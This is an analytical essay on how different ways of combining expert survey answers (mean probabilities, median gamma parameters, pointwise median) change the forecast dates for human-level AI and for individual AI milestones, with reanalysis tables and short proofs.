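The pointwise median reaches 50% at the median of the respondents' fitted 50% years, so the second and third columns should differ mainly because of fitting errors. They differ by less than two years in four of the five rows, and by 6.5 years in the last. Both 99% scenarios have a raw median of exactly 50 years, probably because people like round numbers and many typed 50. Fitting a curve to all three answers breaks up such ties because it also uses each person's answers for 10% and 90%. It is hard to say whether 50 or 56.5 summarizes the last row better.

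The raw means are about one and a half to two and a half times the raw medians, even though the analysts had already discarded every answer above 5,000 years. So not every formula would have produced this agreement.

### Single milestones

The methods agree on HLMI, but that is a single question with a large sample, and the agreement could be luck. The surveys also asked about more specific milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a clothing-store employee or proving publishable theorems. Zhang and colleagues used median parameters for the milestone results in their main text. As a robustness test, they also calculated all the dates from mean probabilities. Their supplement gives both sets of dates for the 2016 answers and their own, which allows dozens of comparisons between the two methods.

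Each person answered only a few milestone questions, so the samples are much smaller than for HLMI, typically between 25 and 50 respondents per milestone. The wording also changed between the surveys. In 2016 the question was when a milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. In 2019 the question was when the milestone would be *achieved and made public*. The horizons in the fixed-years format also changed, from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10.

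The table gives the 50% years for the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys. Decimals are fractions of a year. The last column shows whether each date moved earlier or later between 2016 and 2019, first using median parameters, then using mean probabilities.

| Milestone | Median parameters, 2016 | Median parameters, 2019 | Mean probabilities, 2016 | Mean probabilities, 2019 | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
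| Text to speech like a voice actor | 2025.8 | 2024.8 | 2025.4 | 2023.2 | earlier / earlier |
| Win at Atari | 2033.7 | 2024.3 | 2025.3 | 2023.0 | earlier / earlier |
| Group unseen objects | 2034.8 | 2025.4 | 2023.8 | 2023.0 | earlier / earlier |
| Work out a virtual world's equations | 2041.1 | 2034.6 | 2031.3 | 2030.8 | earlier / earlier |
| Match the best in the Putnam maths contest | 2059.9 | 2030.6 | 2050.3 | 2031.8 | earlier / earlier |
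| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | 2049.5 | 2034.8 | earlier / earlier |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2056.0 | 2044.1 | 2059.8 | 2041.8 | earlier / earlier |
| Transcribe speech in noise | 2026.6 | 2024.9 | 2024.3 | 2025.0 | earlier / later |
| Write simple Python code | 2031.4 | 2028.3 | 2024.7 | 2027.6 | earlier / later |
| Recognise an object from one image | 2031.1 | 2030.5 | 2025.9 | 2028.0 | earlier / later |
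| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2033.1 | 2029.3 | 2026.6 | 2027.0 | earlier / later |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2035.3 | 2028.4 | 2024.8 | 2026.8 | earlier / later |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2038.9 | 2031.2 | 2027.9 | 2028.0 | earlier / later |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2020.6 | 2022.8 | 2019.4 | 2021.7 | later / later |
| Run a phone banking service | 2022.4 | 2025.9 | 2024.7 | 2026.2 | later / later |
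| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2024.4 | 2025.5 | 2024.4 | 2025.8 | later / later |
| Fold laundry | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | 2022.1 | 2025.8 | later / later |
| Write a college history essay | 2025.3 | 2026.9 | 2026.0 | 2026.3 | later / later |

The two 50% years still agree closely for the 2019 answers. Across these 18 milestones and five that were new in 2019, they never differ by more than 3.8 years, and the median gap is 1.1 years. This is a better test than HLMI alone because the milestones range from games that respondents expected AI to master within three years to mathematics that they expected to take it more than twenty.

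The methods do not give the same year for the 2016 answers. They differ by 11 years on two milestones, grouping unseen objects (2034.8 against 2023.8) and composing a Top 40 song (2038.9 against 2027.9). They differ by more than five years on 10 of the 20 milestones with 2016 results (the 18 in the table, plus poker and StarCraft), and median parameters gives the later date for all 10.

Below are the gaps at three points on the curve, in years. They come from our own subtractions, using all 23 milestones for 2019 and all 20 for 2016. (The titles of the original tables mention 90%, but their columns and the matching charts give 75%.)

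| Point on the curve | Middle gap, 2019 | Largest gap, 2019 | Middle gap, 2016 | Largest gap, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 40.5 | 5.5 | 22.5 |

In the 2019 survey, the methods agree best at 50%, as they did for HLMI. Median parameters gives a later year than mean probabilities at the 25% point for all 23 milestones, and an earlier year at the 75% point for 21 of them. For those 21, the curves cross between the two points, usually near 50%. Proving theorems is the most extreme case. Median parameters gives a 50% year of 2044 and mean probabilities gives 2042, but their 75% years are 2059 and 2100, about 40 and 80 years after the survey. The 50% years alone don't show this difference.

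In the 2016 survey, the methods agree only slightly better at the 50% point, where the median gap between them is 4.5 years, than on either side of it, where the gaps are 5.8 and 5.5 years. So the methods agree well at the median for one set of milestone forecasts but not for the other, even though the same team applied the same two procedures to both.

Sample size doesn't explain the contrast, because the 18 shared milestones had about 37 respondents each in 2016 and about 36 in 2019. A mistake in redoing the older calculation also seems unlikely, at least for the mean-probabilities method. Grace and colleagues originally reported 2024 for translation, 2026 for essays and 2049 for a bestselling book, and the recalculated dates match all three.

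Two papers report different years from the same answers to the bestseller question, which can confuse readers. The first report on the 2016 survey says that researchers expected an AI-written bestseller by 2049, while the introduction to the 2019 paper says that researchers in the 2016 survey expected it by 2059.

### When only a few people answer

The methods can give very different years when the sample is very small. Zhang and colleagues also gave milestone questions to the people they had recontacted from 2016, and at most ten people answered about each milestone. In 2019, two people answered the question about grouping unseen objects, for which the mean-probabilities method gives 2033 and the median-parameters method gives 2404.

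The two sets of answers are easy to refit. One person wrote 5, 10 and 20 years for the three probabilities. The other gave a 10% chance within one year, 20% within five and 25% within ten. A gamma curve that rises this quickly and then this slowly has a very small shape and a very large scale, here more than 400 years. The merged curve takes the median of each parameter, which for two people is the average. Its scale is therefore over 200 years, and its shape is about 2, mostly because of the first person's answers. The merged curve reaches 50% after nearly 400 years, while the two people's own curves reach it after about 10 and 60 years.

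The failure that the last section showed with invented experts also occurs here, in published data. Zhang and colleagues don't base a headline on these two respondents. The failure matters more as a warning about subgroups, because analysts often split survey samples by country, seniority or employer, and some of the resulting groups are small.

The bestseller question had only one respondent in this group, so there was nothing to merge. The two methods agree to within a tenth of a year in both surveys (2066.3 and 2066.2 for the 2016 answer, 2086.0 and 2085.9 for the 2019 one). This suggests that both methods start from the same fitted curves and that the gaps elsewhere arise in the merging.

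### A trend that depends on the method

The disagreement over the 2016 milestones affects one of the 2019 paper's main findings. Using median parameters, Zhang and colleagues report that 13 of the 18 shared milestones moved earlier between the two surveys, and they take this as a sign of growing optimism about AI progress. They don't give a count using mean probabilities. By our count from their tables, only 7 of the 18 moved earlier on that measure, and most moved later.

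All six that change direction move earlier by median parameters and later by mean probabilities. Two of them, assembling LEGO sets and composing a Top 40 song, appear in the paper's introduction as examples of tasks on which the 2019 respondents seemed more optimistic. The LEGO date moved 6.9 years earlier by median parameters and two years later by mean probabilities. For the song, the shifts were 7.7 years earlier and about a month later.

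The 11 later dates, none of which moved by more than four years, could reflect the change in the question alone rather than greater pessimism among researchers. The 2019 question used a stricter criterion, since a lab may be able to do something years before anyone chooses to do it and publish the result. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that only a move to an *earlier* date is clear evidence of a change in beliefs. The choice of method therefore matters, because switching methods cuts the number of earlier dates from 13 to 7.

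The largest shifts appear under both methods. Using median parameters, the date for the Putnam contest moved earlier by 29 years, the bestseller by 25 and theorem proving by 12. Using mean probabilities, the shifts are about 18, 15 and 18 years. Researchers clearly expected these three milestones much sooner in 2019 than in 2016, although the choice of method affects which of them moved most. Whether milestones in general had moved closer depends on the method.

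The paper's significance tests don't settle the matter, because they too use the median-parameters curves. Zhang and colleagues compared the curves from the two surveys using two statistics, one based on the area between them (the Wasserstein metric) and the other on the largest vertical distance (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). They found significant differences on three milestones with the first statistic (grouping unseen objects, winning at Atari and the Putnam contest) and none that held up with the second. With mean probabilities, the date for grouping objects moved by less than a year and the date for Atari by a little over two, compared with more than nine years each with median parameters. Only the Putnam result looks at all like one that mean probabilities would also have produced.

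### Which year is closer to what people wrote?

When two methods differ by eleven years, it helps to look at the raw answers. The supplement to the 2019 paper gives the median answer to each 2016 milestone question, separately for the two formats. The fixed-probabilities answers give a raw median directly. For the fixed-years answers, one can look for the horizon at which the median probability reaches 50%.

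For winning at Atari, 18 people answered in the first format and 19 in the second. In the first group, the median 50% year was 10 years away. In the second, the median probability for 10 years was 50%. Both groups' answers therefore give a median of 2026. The mean-probabilities method gives 2025.3. The median-parameters method gives 2033.7, and its curve doesn't reach 25% until 2027.5. The main text of the paper uses the 2033 date.

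Here is the same check for seven of the 2016 milestones:

| Milestone | Raw median, fixed probabilities | Raw 50% point, fixed years | Median parameters | Mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to speech | 2026 | 2026 | 2025.8 | 2025.4 |
| Win at Atari | 2026 | 2026 | 2033.7 | 2025.3 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2026 | 2031.4 | 2024.7 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | before 2026 | 2035.3 | 2024.8 |
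| Group unseen objects | about 2021 | 2026 | 2034.8 | 2023.8 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | 2036 | 2038.9 | 2027.9 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | after 2066 | 2056.0 | 2059.8 |

The five rows from Atari to the Top 40 song have the same problem, which is that the median-parameters year is later than the raw figures from both formats, by between about two and nine years. When two halves of a sample disagree, a combined date beyond both is much harder to defend than one between them. For these five milestones, the median-parameters curve is also later than the mean-probabilities curve at 25%, 50% and 75%, so the whole forecast has shifted, whereas the curves for HLMI cross near the middle.

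The check shows that the large gaps in the 2016 milestones come mostly from median parameters departing from the answers. It doesn't show that averaging probabilities is better in general. The raw medians come from groups of between 10 and 24 people, so a few different respondents could move them by years, and a median isn't quite what mean probabilities estimates. On theorem proving, both methods give a date well before either raw figure, with mean probabilities missing by at least six years and median parameters by ten.

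Text to speech makes this harder to explain. It comes from the same survey as Atari and Python and has the same raw figures, ten years in both formats, but the two methods agree to within half a year and both are within a year of the raw answers. So the 2016 survey and the median-parameters formula aren't enough to produce a large gap, and the particular set of answers to each question must matter too. Zhang and colleagues plot the two sets of milestone dates side by side, but they don't comment on the gaps or explain why the 2016 answers produce so many more of them than the answers to their own survey.

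## Why do the medians agree when the rest of the curve does not?

For HLMI and most of the 2019 milestones, the mean-probabilities curve starts above the median-based curve, meets it near 50% and then falls below it. The mean-probabilities curve is flatter because it includes the disagreement between respondents. The two curves meet near 50% when respondents who put the probability for that year above 50% roughly balance those who put it below. That balance depends on the answers, so the medians can also disagree.

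### Disagreement flattens the averaged curve

The mean-probabilities forecast is a mixture of everyone's curves, and its spread has two parts. Suppose respondent $i$'s curve has mean arrival time $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ (the average squared distance of the dates from their mean), and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. The law of total variance then gives the variance of the combined forecast:

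$$\operatorname{Var}(T_{\text{mean}})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the average of the individual variances, and the second is the variance of the individual means. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves this for averaging expert judgements in general. The second term is zero only if everyone has the same mean, so any disagreement about the mean date makes the combined forecast wider than the typical individual one.

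Suppose three experts have bell-shaped curves centred 30, 50 and 70 years from now, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 years. The variance of the averaged curve is the average variance, 100, plus the variance of the means, about 267, so its standard deviation is about 19 years. Nearly three quarters of that variance comes from disagreement between the experts. The pointwise median is the middle expert's curve, with a standard deviation of 10 years.

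| Method | 10% point | 50% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probabilities | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Pointwise median | 37 | 50 | 63 |

If the outer experts move to 10 and 90 years, the averaged curve becomes even flatter, but the pointwise median doesn't change. Both curves still reach 50% after 50 years.

Averaging the years at each probability (quantile averaging) also leaves out the second term. In this example it gives the middle expert's curve again. The method averages the experts' medians and the widths of their intervals. If every expert's 10% and 90% points are 26 years apart, the combined forecast's will be too, even if the experts' medians are a century apart. Cooke proves that the variance of the quantile average never exceeds the average individual variance, and he worries that such a forecast will be overconfident.

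The pointwise median also usually produces a narrower forecast than the averaged probabilities. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves this for independent, well-calibrated experts whose curves differ only in position and width. The gamma curves fitted to the timeline surveys also differ in shape, so the proof doesn't cover them, but Adamczewski still found a narrower forecast in every 2023 comparison he plotted. Some invented examples are exceptions, such as Panel B, where the pointwise median reached 10% slightly before the averaged curve did.

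Zhang and colleagues also think their median-parameters curve is probably steep in part because the gamma distribution forces every forecast to reach 100% eventually. This may explain part of the difference from the LOESS curve, which involves no gamma fits. It can't by itself explain the difference from the mean-probabilities curve, which averages the same gamma fits. An average of many gamma curves can stay well below 100% for centuries if some respondents have very late dates, which a single gamma curve with middling parameters cannot do.

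### Why the curves cross, and where

A flatter curve doesn't have to cross a steeper one. It could lie below it at every date. For the two kinds of averaging, though, there is a neat argument that they must cross. The mean arrival time of a forecast equals the area between its CDF and the 100% line, and this area can be added up in vertical or horizontal strips:

$$\mu=\int_0^\infty\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)\,dt=\int_0^1F^{-1}(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

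A forecast's mean arrival time is the area above its cumulative probability curve, measured from the present. Averaging everyone's probabilities for each year, or everyone's years for each probability, averages these areas. Both combined forecasts therefore have the same mean arrival time, which is the average of the individual means. If one combined curve were above the other throughout, it would have less area above it and an earlier mean. So the two curves cross at least once unless they are identical.

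*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proves that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance. It also proves a stronger result, which Taylor and Meng restate, for the case when all the experts have the same symmetric, single-peaked curve, shifted earlier or later, and their means lie symmetrically around a common centre. In that case, any interval that contains the median is at least as narrow under quantile averaging as under probability averaging. By symmetry, both combined curves reach 50% at the common centre, so they cross there. The three bell-shaped experts meet these conditions.

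Real timeline answers don't, and the surveys don't use quantile averaging anyway. Taylor and Meng note that median aggregation doesn't preserve the average of the means, so the area argument can't show that the pointwise median must cross the mean-probabilities curve, and we need a separate argument for it.

One can instead look at everyone's probabilities for a single year. In an early year, most respondents typically give low probabilities. Nobody can go below zero, but a minority can go far above the rest, so the average is higher than the median. In a late year, most respondents are near 100% and a few are far lower, so the average is lower than the median. The average and median curves are both continuous, so if the average starts above the median and ends below it, they are equal in some year in between.

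For the two 50% years to agree, that crossing has to happen near 50%. Let $m$ be the year in which the pointwise median reaches 50%. Half the respondents are then at or above 50% and half are at or below it. The average is also 50% in that year if the amounts above and below cancel:

$$\sum_{F_i(m)>1/2}\left(F_i(m)-\tfrac12\right)=\sum_{F_i(m)<1/2}\left(\tfrac12-F_i(m)\right)$$

However lopsided the answers are, the average at $m$ must lie between 25% and 75%. It is lowest when half the respondents answer zero and the other half answer exactly 50%, and highest when half answer 50% and half answer 100%. The 50% year of the pointwise median must therefore lie between the 25% and 75% years of the mean-probabilities curve. This limit is too loose to explain a close match. The published 2023 curve for HLMI passes 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, so the limit would still allow the two 50% years to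 differ by decades.

Even when the two sides almost cancel, the remaining difference has to be converted from percentage points into years. If $t_{\text{mean}}$ is the 50% year of the mean-probabilities curve, then approximately

$$t_{\text{mean}}-m\approx\frac{0.5-F_{\text{mean}}(m)}{F'_{\text{mean}}(m)}$$

where $F'_{\text{mean}}(m)$ is the slope of the averaged curve, in probability per year. The same imbalance produces a small gap on a steep curve and a large one on a flat curve.

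The raw 2023 answers allow a rough check of this balance without any fitted curves. These are the probabilities in the fixed-years format, from Adamczewski's tabulation:

| Event and horizon | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 years | 0% | 10% | 18.3% | 50% |
| HLMI, 20 years | 4% | 30% | 34.7% | 75% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 10% | 50% | 54.6% | 95% |
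| FAOL, 10 years | 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10% |
| FAOL, 20 years | 0% | 2% | 12.3% | 30% |
| FAOL, 50 years | 0% | 10% | 24.7% | 60% |

For HLMI, the median probability reaches 50% at the 40-year horizon, where the mean is 54.6%. The mean rises by about one percentage point a year between the last two horizons, so it reaches 50% roughly five years before the median does. The two dates are fairly close because the answers, though widely spread, are fairly evenly balanced around the median, with the 15th percentile 40 points below it and the 85th percentile 45 points above it at the 40-year horizon.

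### When opinion is lopsided

Panel C consists of three experts with exponential curves whose 50% years are 20, 25 and 500 years away. Here the agreement breaks down:

| Method | 10% point | 50% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probabilities | 5.1 | 41 | 868 |
| Pointwise median | 3.8 | 25 | 83 |

Taking the median parameters gives the same dates as taking the pointwise median, because all three curves have a shape of 1. After 25 years, the experts' curves are at 58%, 50% and 3%. The first is only 8 points above 50%, while the third is 47 points below, so the average is 37%. The average reaches 50% 16 years later.

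The averaged curve is below the middle expert's at every date, even the earliest, because the optimistic expert is barely more optimistic than the middle one. The two curves can avoid crossing because their mean arrival times differ, at about 262 years for the averaged curve and 36 for the middle expert's.

The 500-year expert's extreme date explains only part of the gap between the two methods. If that expert said "never", the mean-probabilities answer would rise only from 41 years to 45. If the 20-year expert were instead replaced by one whose 50% year is 2 years away, the mean-probabilities answer would fall to 23 years, close to the pointwise median, which would still be 25. The new expert is almost certain of arrival by year 25, which offsets the 500-year expert's near-zero probability. The two methods can therefore give similar medians even when the experts' dates are very unbalanced,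 as long as their probabilities of arrival by a given year balance out.

Of the real questions, FAOL is where one would most expect trouble, because its mean probability at the 50-year horizon in the fixed-years format is about two and a half times the median. Adamczewski also examined the fitted curves year by year and found extremely skewed opinion for 2040 and 2060. A large majority gave very low probabilities, and a minority with much higher ones pulled the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. By 2200, the median had overtaken the mean. For 2500, most respondents were nearly certain, but a sizeable group gave probabilities low enough to keep the mean far below the median. Answers for HLMI followed the same general sequence, but they were less skewed and never split so sharply into two clusters.

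The mean-probabilities curve for FAOL reaches 50% in 2116, soon after the dates for which Adamczewski found two clusters. This may explain why he reported very similar median years from the published method and his own, even for this question. When two camps of about equal size give probabilities near 0% and near 100%, the average is close to 50%, although hardly anyone holds that view.

Agreement of this kind is fragile. If 52% of respondents give a probability near 100% for a particular year and 48% give one near zero, the median probability is near 100% and the mean is about 52%. If four respondents in every hundred then move from the first group to the second, the median drops to near zero, while the mean falls only to about 48%. But a small change in the mean can move the year in which it reaches 50% a long way, because the published FAOL curve is flat. The curve passes 20% in 2051,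 50% in 2116 and 80% in 2843, so each percentage point takes about two years on average between 20% and 50%, and about 24 years between 50% and 80%.

Adamczewski notes that differences in question framing account for part of the wide range of answers. The camps may therefore also be partly an effect of the survey, and a curve with two peaks doesn't prove that the profession contains two schools of thought.

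### The middle probability and the middle year

Adamczewski had no proof that taking the median probability for each year always gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. There is a short proof for an odd number of respondents whose curves are continuous and strictly increasing.

Let there be $n=2r+1$ respondents, and fix a year $t$ and a probability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Because each curve always rises, respondent $i$ gives at least probability $\alpha$ for year $t$ exactly when that respondent's curve has reached $\alpha$ by year $t$:

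$$F_i(t)\ge\alpha\iff F_i^{-1}(\alpha)\le t$$

The middle of $2r+1$ probabilities is at least $\alpha$ exactly when at least $r+1$ of them are. Likewise, the middle of $2r+1$ years is no later than $t$ exactly when at least $r+1$ of them are no later than $t$. The equivalence above means that both statements count the same people, so

$$\operatorname{median}_i F_i(t)\ge\alpha\iff\operatorname{median}_i F_i^{-1}(\alpha)\le t$$

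The curve of median probabilities has therefore reached $\alpha$ by year $t$ if and only if the median year for $\alpha$ is $t$ or earlier. This holds for every year and every probability, so the two curves are identical.

Taylor and Meng extend the result to medians taken along a slanted line across the chart. The same kind of counting works because a line that slopes down to the right crosses each rising curve only once.

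If someone's curve stays flat at 30% from 2040 to 2060, it equals 30% in more than one year. Taking the earliest of those years restores the result. A gamma curve has no flat stretches, though a computer may create one by rounding values near zero or one.

With an even number of respondents, the two curves differ only because the usual median averages the two middle values. The lower middle probability corresponds to the later middle year, and the higher probability to the earlier year. The curves still coincide if an analyst consistently uses one of these pairs instead of averaging.

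The difference is normally negligible in a large survey, but it can be large if opinion splits exactly in half. Suppose 100 people have exponential curves with a 50% year 20 years away, and another 100 have curves with a 50% year 100 years away. The middle two respondents are then one from each group. Averaging their probabilities gives a median of 41 years, and averaging their years gives 60. With one more person in the early group, both versions give 20 years, and with one more in the late group instead, both give 100. A real sample is unlikely to divide so exactly, but when answers have two peaks, as they do for FAOL, it is worth checking how far apart the middle respondents are.

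### A curve that no respondent holds

With an odd number of respondents, the pointwise median at every date equals one respondent's probability for that date. The median-parameters method may give a probability that matches no respondent's, because it can take its shape from one person and its scale from another.

Combining parameters is sound for some families of curves. Busetti (2017) notes in *Quantile Aggregation of Density Forecasts* that averaging the years of bell-shaped curves produces another bell-shaped curve, and that averaging their parameters gives the same result. Something similar holds for gamma curves that all have the same shape. They differ only in how far the time axis is stretched, so they never cross, and the curve with the median scale is the middle one. This is why median parameters matched the pointwise median in Panels A and C. When the shapes also differ, the median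 shape and median scale together may not describe the middle opinion.

Consider three invented respondents:

| Respondent | Shape | Scale | Own 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 20 | 5 years away |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 11 years away |
| Third | 2 | 40 | 67 years away |

The median shape is 2, from the third respondent, and the median scale is 20, from the first. The curve with these two parameters belongs to none of the three. It reaches 50% after 34 years, although two of the three respondents have 50% years no more than 11 years away. The other methods stay much closer to those two:

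| Method | 25% point | 50% point | 75% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probabilities | 6 | 14 | 43 |
| Pointwise median | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Median parameters | 19 | 34 | 54 |

The median-parameters method gives later dates than the mean-probabilities method at all three points, as it did for winning at Atari, assembling LEGO and several other 2016 milestones. Leaving out the disagreement between respondents can't produce this pattern on its own, because it would make the curve steeper, with later dates at the bottom and earlier ones at the top. Something else seems to have moved the whole curve later, and taking separate medians of shape and scale can do that.

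This makes it a plausible cause of the 2016 gaps, and the two-person answer that produced the year 2404 shows that it can happen with real respondents. But that doesn't establish it as the cause for samples of 30 or 40. Mismatched parameters can also make the combined date too early, as they did in Panel B, so this explanation would still have to account for why all the large 2016 gaps were in the other direction and why the answers collected in 2019 produced so few large gaps.

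The different horizons may have contributed. In 2016, someone who expected a milestone within three years might have answered 100% at all three horizons (10, 20 and 50 years). Many gamma curves fit those answers almost perfectly, including one with shape 1 and scale 1 and another with shape 5 and scale 0.5. Which one an optimisation routine returns may depend on where its search began. All these curves are near 100% by year ten, so the choice hardly affects the mean-probabilities curve from then on, but it can affect the median shape and the median scale. The 2019 horizons of 1, 5 and 10 years would have made such answers rarer, but they would have encouraged people who expected distant dates to answer 0% three times. Those answers also leave the parameters poorly determined, so it isn't clear that the 2019 format was less prone to this problem.

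A direct test would be to take the pointwise median of the gamma curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the 2016 milestone answers. Both methods would then start from the same individual curves, so if the late dates for Atari and LEGO disappeared, the cause would be taking separate medians of shape and scale. If the dates stayed late, the cause would be in the fitted curves or the answers themselves.

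## Which choices do move the median year?

Two formulas for combining the 2016 HLMI answers gave dates three years apart for a 50% chance of HLMI. How the questions are asked has a much larger effect. In 2023, the median year for HLMI was 17 years later among respondents who gave probabilities than among those who gave dates, and the median was 69 years later when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. The median also depends on when the survey took place and on how analysts treat people who think the event may never happen.

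### Dates or probabilities

ESPAI's organisers assign the two question formats at random, so the two groups should hold the same views on average. But in Adamczewski's tabulation of the 2023 HLMI answers, the median answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format and within 40 years in the fixed-years format. The times for a 10% chance also differed by a factor of two, at 5 and 10 years respectively.

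Fitting curves to the answers hardly changes this. Grace and colleagues report 50% points 17 and 34 years away for the two formats, which means 2040 and 2057. Their headline year of 2047 lies in between because they weight the formats equally. Using only one format, with the same population in the same month, would have moved the headline year seven years earlier or ten years later.

The effect also appears outside HLMI. When asked about automating the work of retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the other format, 2043 was the 85th percentile of the years given for a 50% chance, so a large majority named an earlier year.

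Zhang and colleagues measured the format effect in 2019 with a regression. They predicted the natural logarithm of each person's waiting time until a 50% chance of HLMI from the format, the person's background and several other variables. The coefficient on the fixed-probabilities format was −0.570. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of −0.570 corresponds to a ratio of

$$\frac{t_{\text{fixed probabilities}}}{t_{\text{fixed years}}}=e^{-0.570}\approx0.57$$

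The waiting times in the fixed-probabilities format were therefore 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. The paper calls them "57% shorter", which treats the coefficient as a percentage. That shortcut works for small coefficients but not for one this large. A wait of 40 years becomes about 23 years, not 17. The paper similarly overstates the effect of where people studied. It says that respondents with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America, but the coefficient in the model it refers to is −0.472, which means 38% shorter.

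The standard error on the format coefficient is 0.195, so the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 61% shorter. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these results to mention that none would survive Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers test many variables at once. The 2019 regression alone would be moderate evidence, but Grace and colleagues also found later dates in the fixed-years format in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 ratio of one half is close to the corrected 2019 figure. It would be hard to attribute all of these results to chance.

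Nobody has established why the formats differ. Zhang and colleagues leave that question to future research, along with which format gives better forecasts. The fixed-probabilities format may make it harder to express doubt. It asks when the chance will reach 50%, so a sceptic has to name a date, type an enormous number or write "never", and many probably just name a date. If the survey gives three horizons instead, a sceptic can write a low probability for each.

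### Tasks or occupations

The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL in 2116. (One table in Adamczewski's reanalysis gives 2110 for FAOL. His text and the original paper both give 2116, and the paper's waiting time of 93 years fits that date. The HLMI curve happens to reach 80% in 2110, so the table may contain a copying error.)

The HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027 and the FAOL curve in 2037, a gap of only 10 years. Part of the 69-year gap between the medians therefore arises because the FAOL curve rises slowly. But the probabilities also differ substantially. By 2047, when HLMI is at 50%, FAOL is at about 17%, based on interpolation between the published points.

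Curve fitting didn't create the gap either, since the raw medians in the fixed-probabilities format were also far apart, at 20 and 70 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the difference. If the two questions describe the same event, they write, the difference would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that people respond to the wording as well as the substance. But the questions also differ in other ways, each of which might explain it.

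One difference is that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expected a war or an economic collapse could therefore give a later date for FAOL without contradicting themselves. This seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, however, because a large share of respondents would have to expect a disruption that holds AI back for decades, and to have noticed that only one question excludes it.

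The question asked just before the FAOL question is a more promising candidate. Respondents dated FAOL right after dating an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and someone who has just answered 80 years for that occupation can hardly answer 30 for all occupations. The HLMI question has no such exercise before it, so people may picture typical tasks and forget the hardest ones.

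People may also understand "task" more narrowly than Grace and colleagues intended. A task can sound like something short and well specified, such as transcribing a recording, whereas an occupation includes handling vague instructions, taking responsibility and often doing manual work. On that reading, machines could do every task and still be unable to do some jobs, so the two questions would have different answers.

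Finally, some respondents may have dated the point at which machines actually replace workers, although the question tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), wrongly describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", so respondents could have misread the definition too.

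Another question in the 2023 survey gives some indirect evidence on whether the HLMI or the FAOL date is the outlier. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolated at a constant pace, the answers give a median projection of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the question concerns single research areas, and an area might reach human level long before anyone can automate a whole occupation.

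The share of tasks in the definition also moves the median. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of human tasks doubled the raw median for many separate systems from 25 years to 50. This is one reason to be careful when comparing the 2019 survey, which used a 90% threshold, with the ESPAI rounds.

Researchers could test the HLMI–FAOL gap directly by asking the same people both questions in random order. If respondents changed one answer to match the other after seeing both, that would favour a framing effect, but if they kept the dates decades apart and could explain why, the questions would have to count as different.

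### One date from two questions

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question. He pooled the answers to both before merging them, and resampled the smaller set of FAOL answers so that each question had equal weight. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Adamczewski bases his case partly on the similarity of the two definitions and partly on how readers use the results. He thinks that one number will spread whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets people choose the one that suits them. He looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He argues that the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, has become the headline figure without anyone having made a case for it.

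He also argues that critics of pooling are inconsistent. Grace and colleagues kept the two definitions apart but combined the two formats, even though the formats also produce very different answers. Anyone who objects to mixing framings at all would have to publish four forecasts.

One objection is that 2073 averages answers to different questions. The comparison with formats doesn't fully answer this objection, because the organisers define the event the same way in both formats. Whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event depends on what respondents took "task" and "occupation" to mean, and nobody knows that. If respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. Pooling makes sense if they had the same event in mind, but the equal weighting would still have to be justified.

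The median year depends heavily on the weights given to the HLMI and FAOL questions. Straight lines between the known points of each published curve give an approximation of it, and averaging the two approximations with equal weight gives a 50% year of about 2081. (The real curves probably rise above these lines, which would make the date somewhat earlier and closer to Adamczewski's.) Weighting each question by its number of respondents instead, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, gives about 2068. Pooling therefore replaces a choice between two published dates with a choice of weights, which readers are less likely to notice.

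Adamczewski rates his confidence that pooling is an improvement as only "moderate". For 2048, the middle half of the pooled probabilities runs from 1% to 60%. He grants that purists could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", rather than divided, because the framing matters so much.

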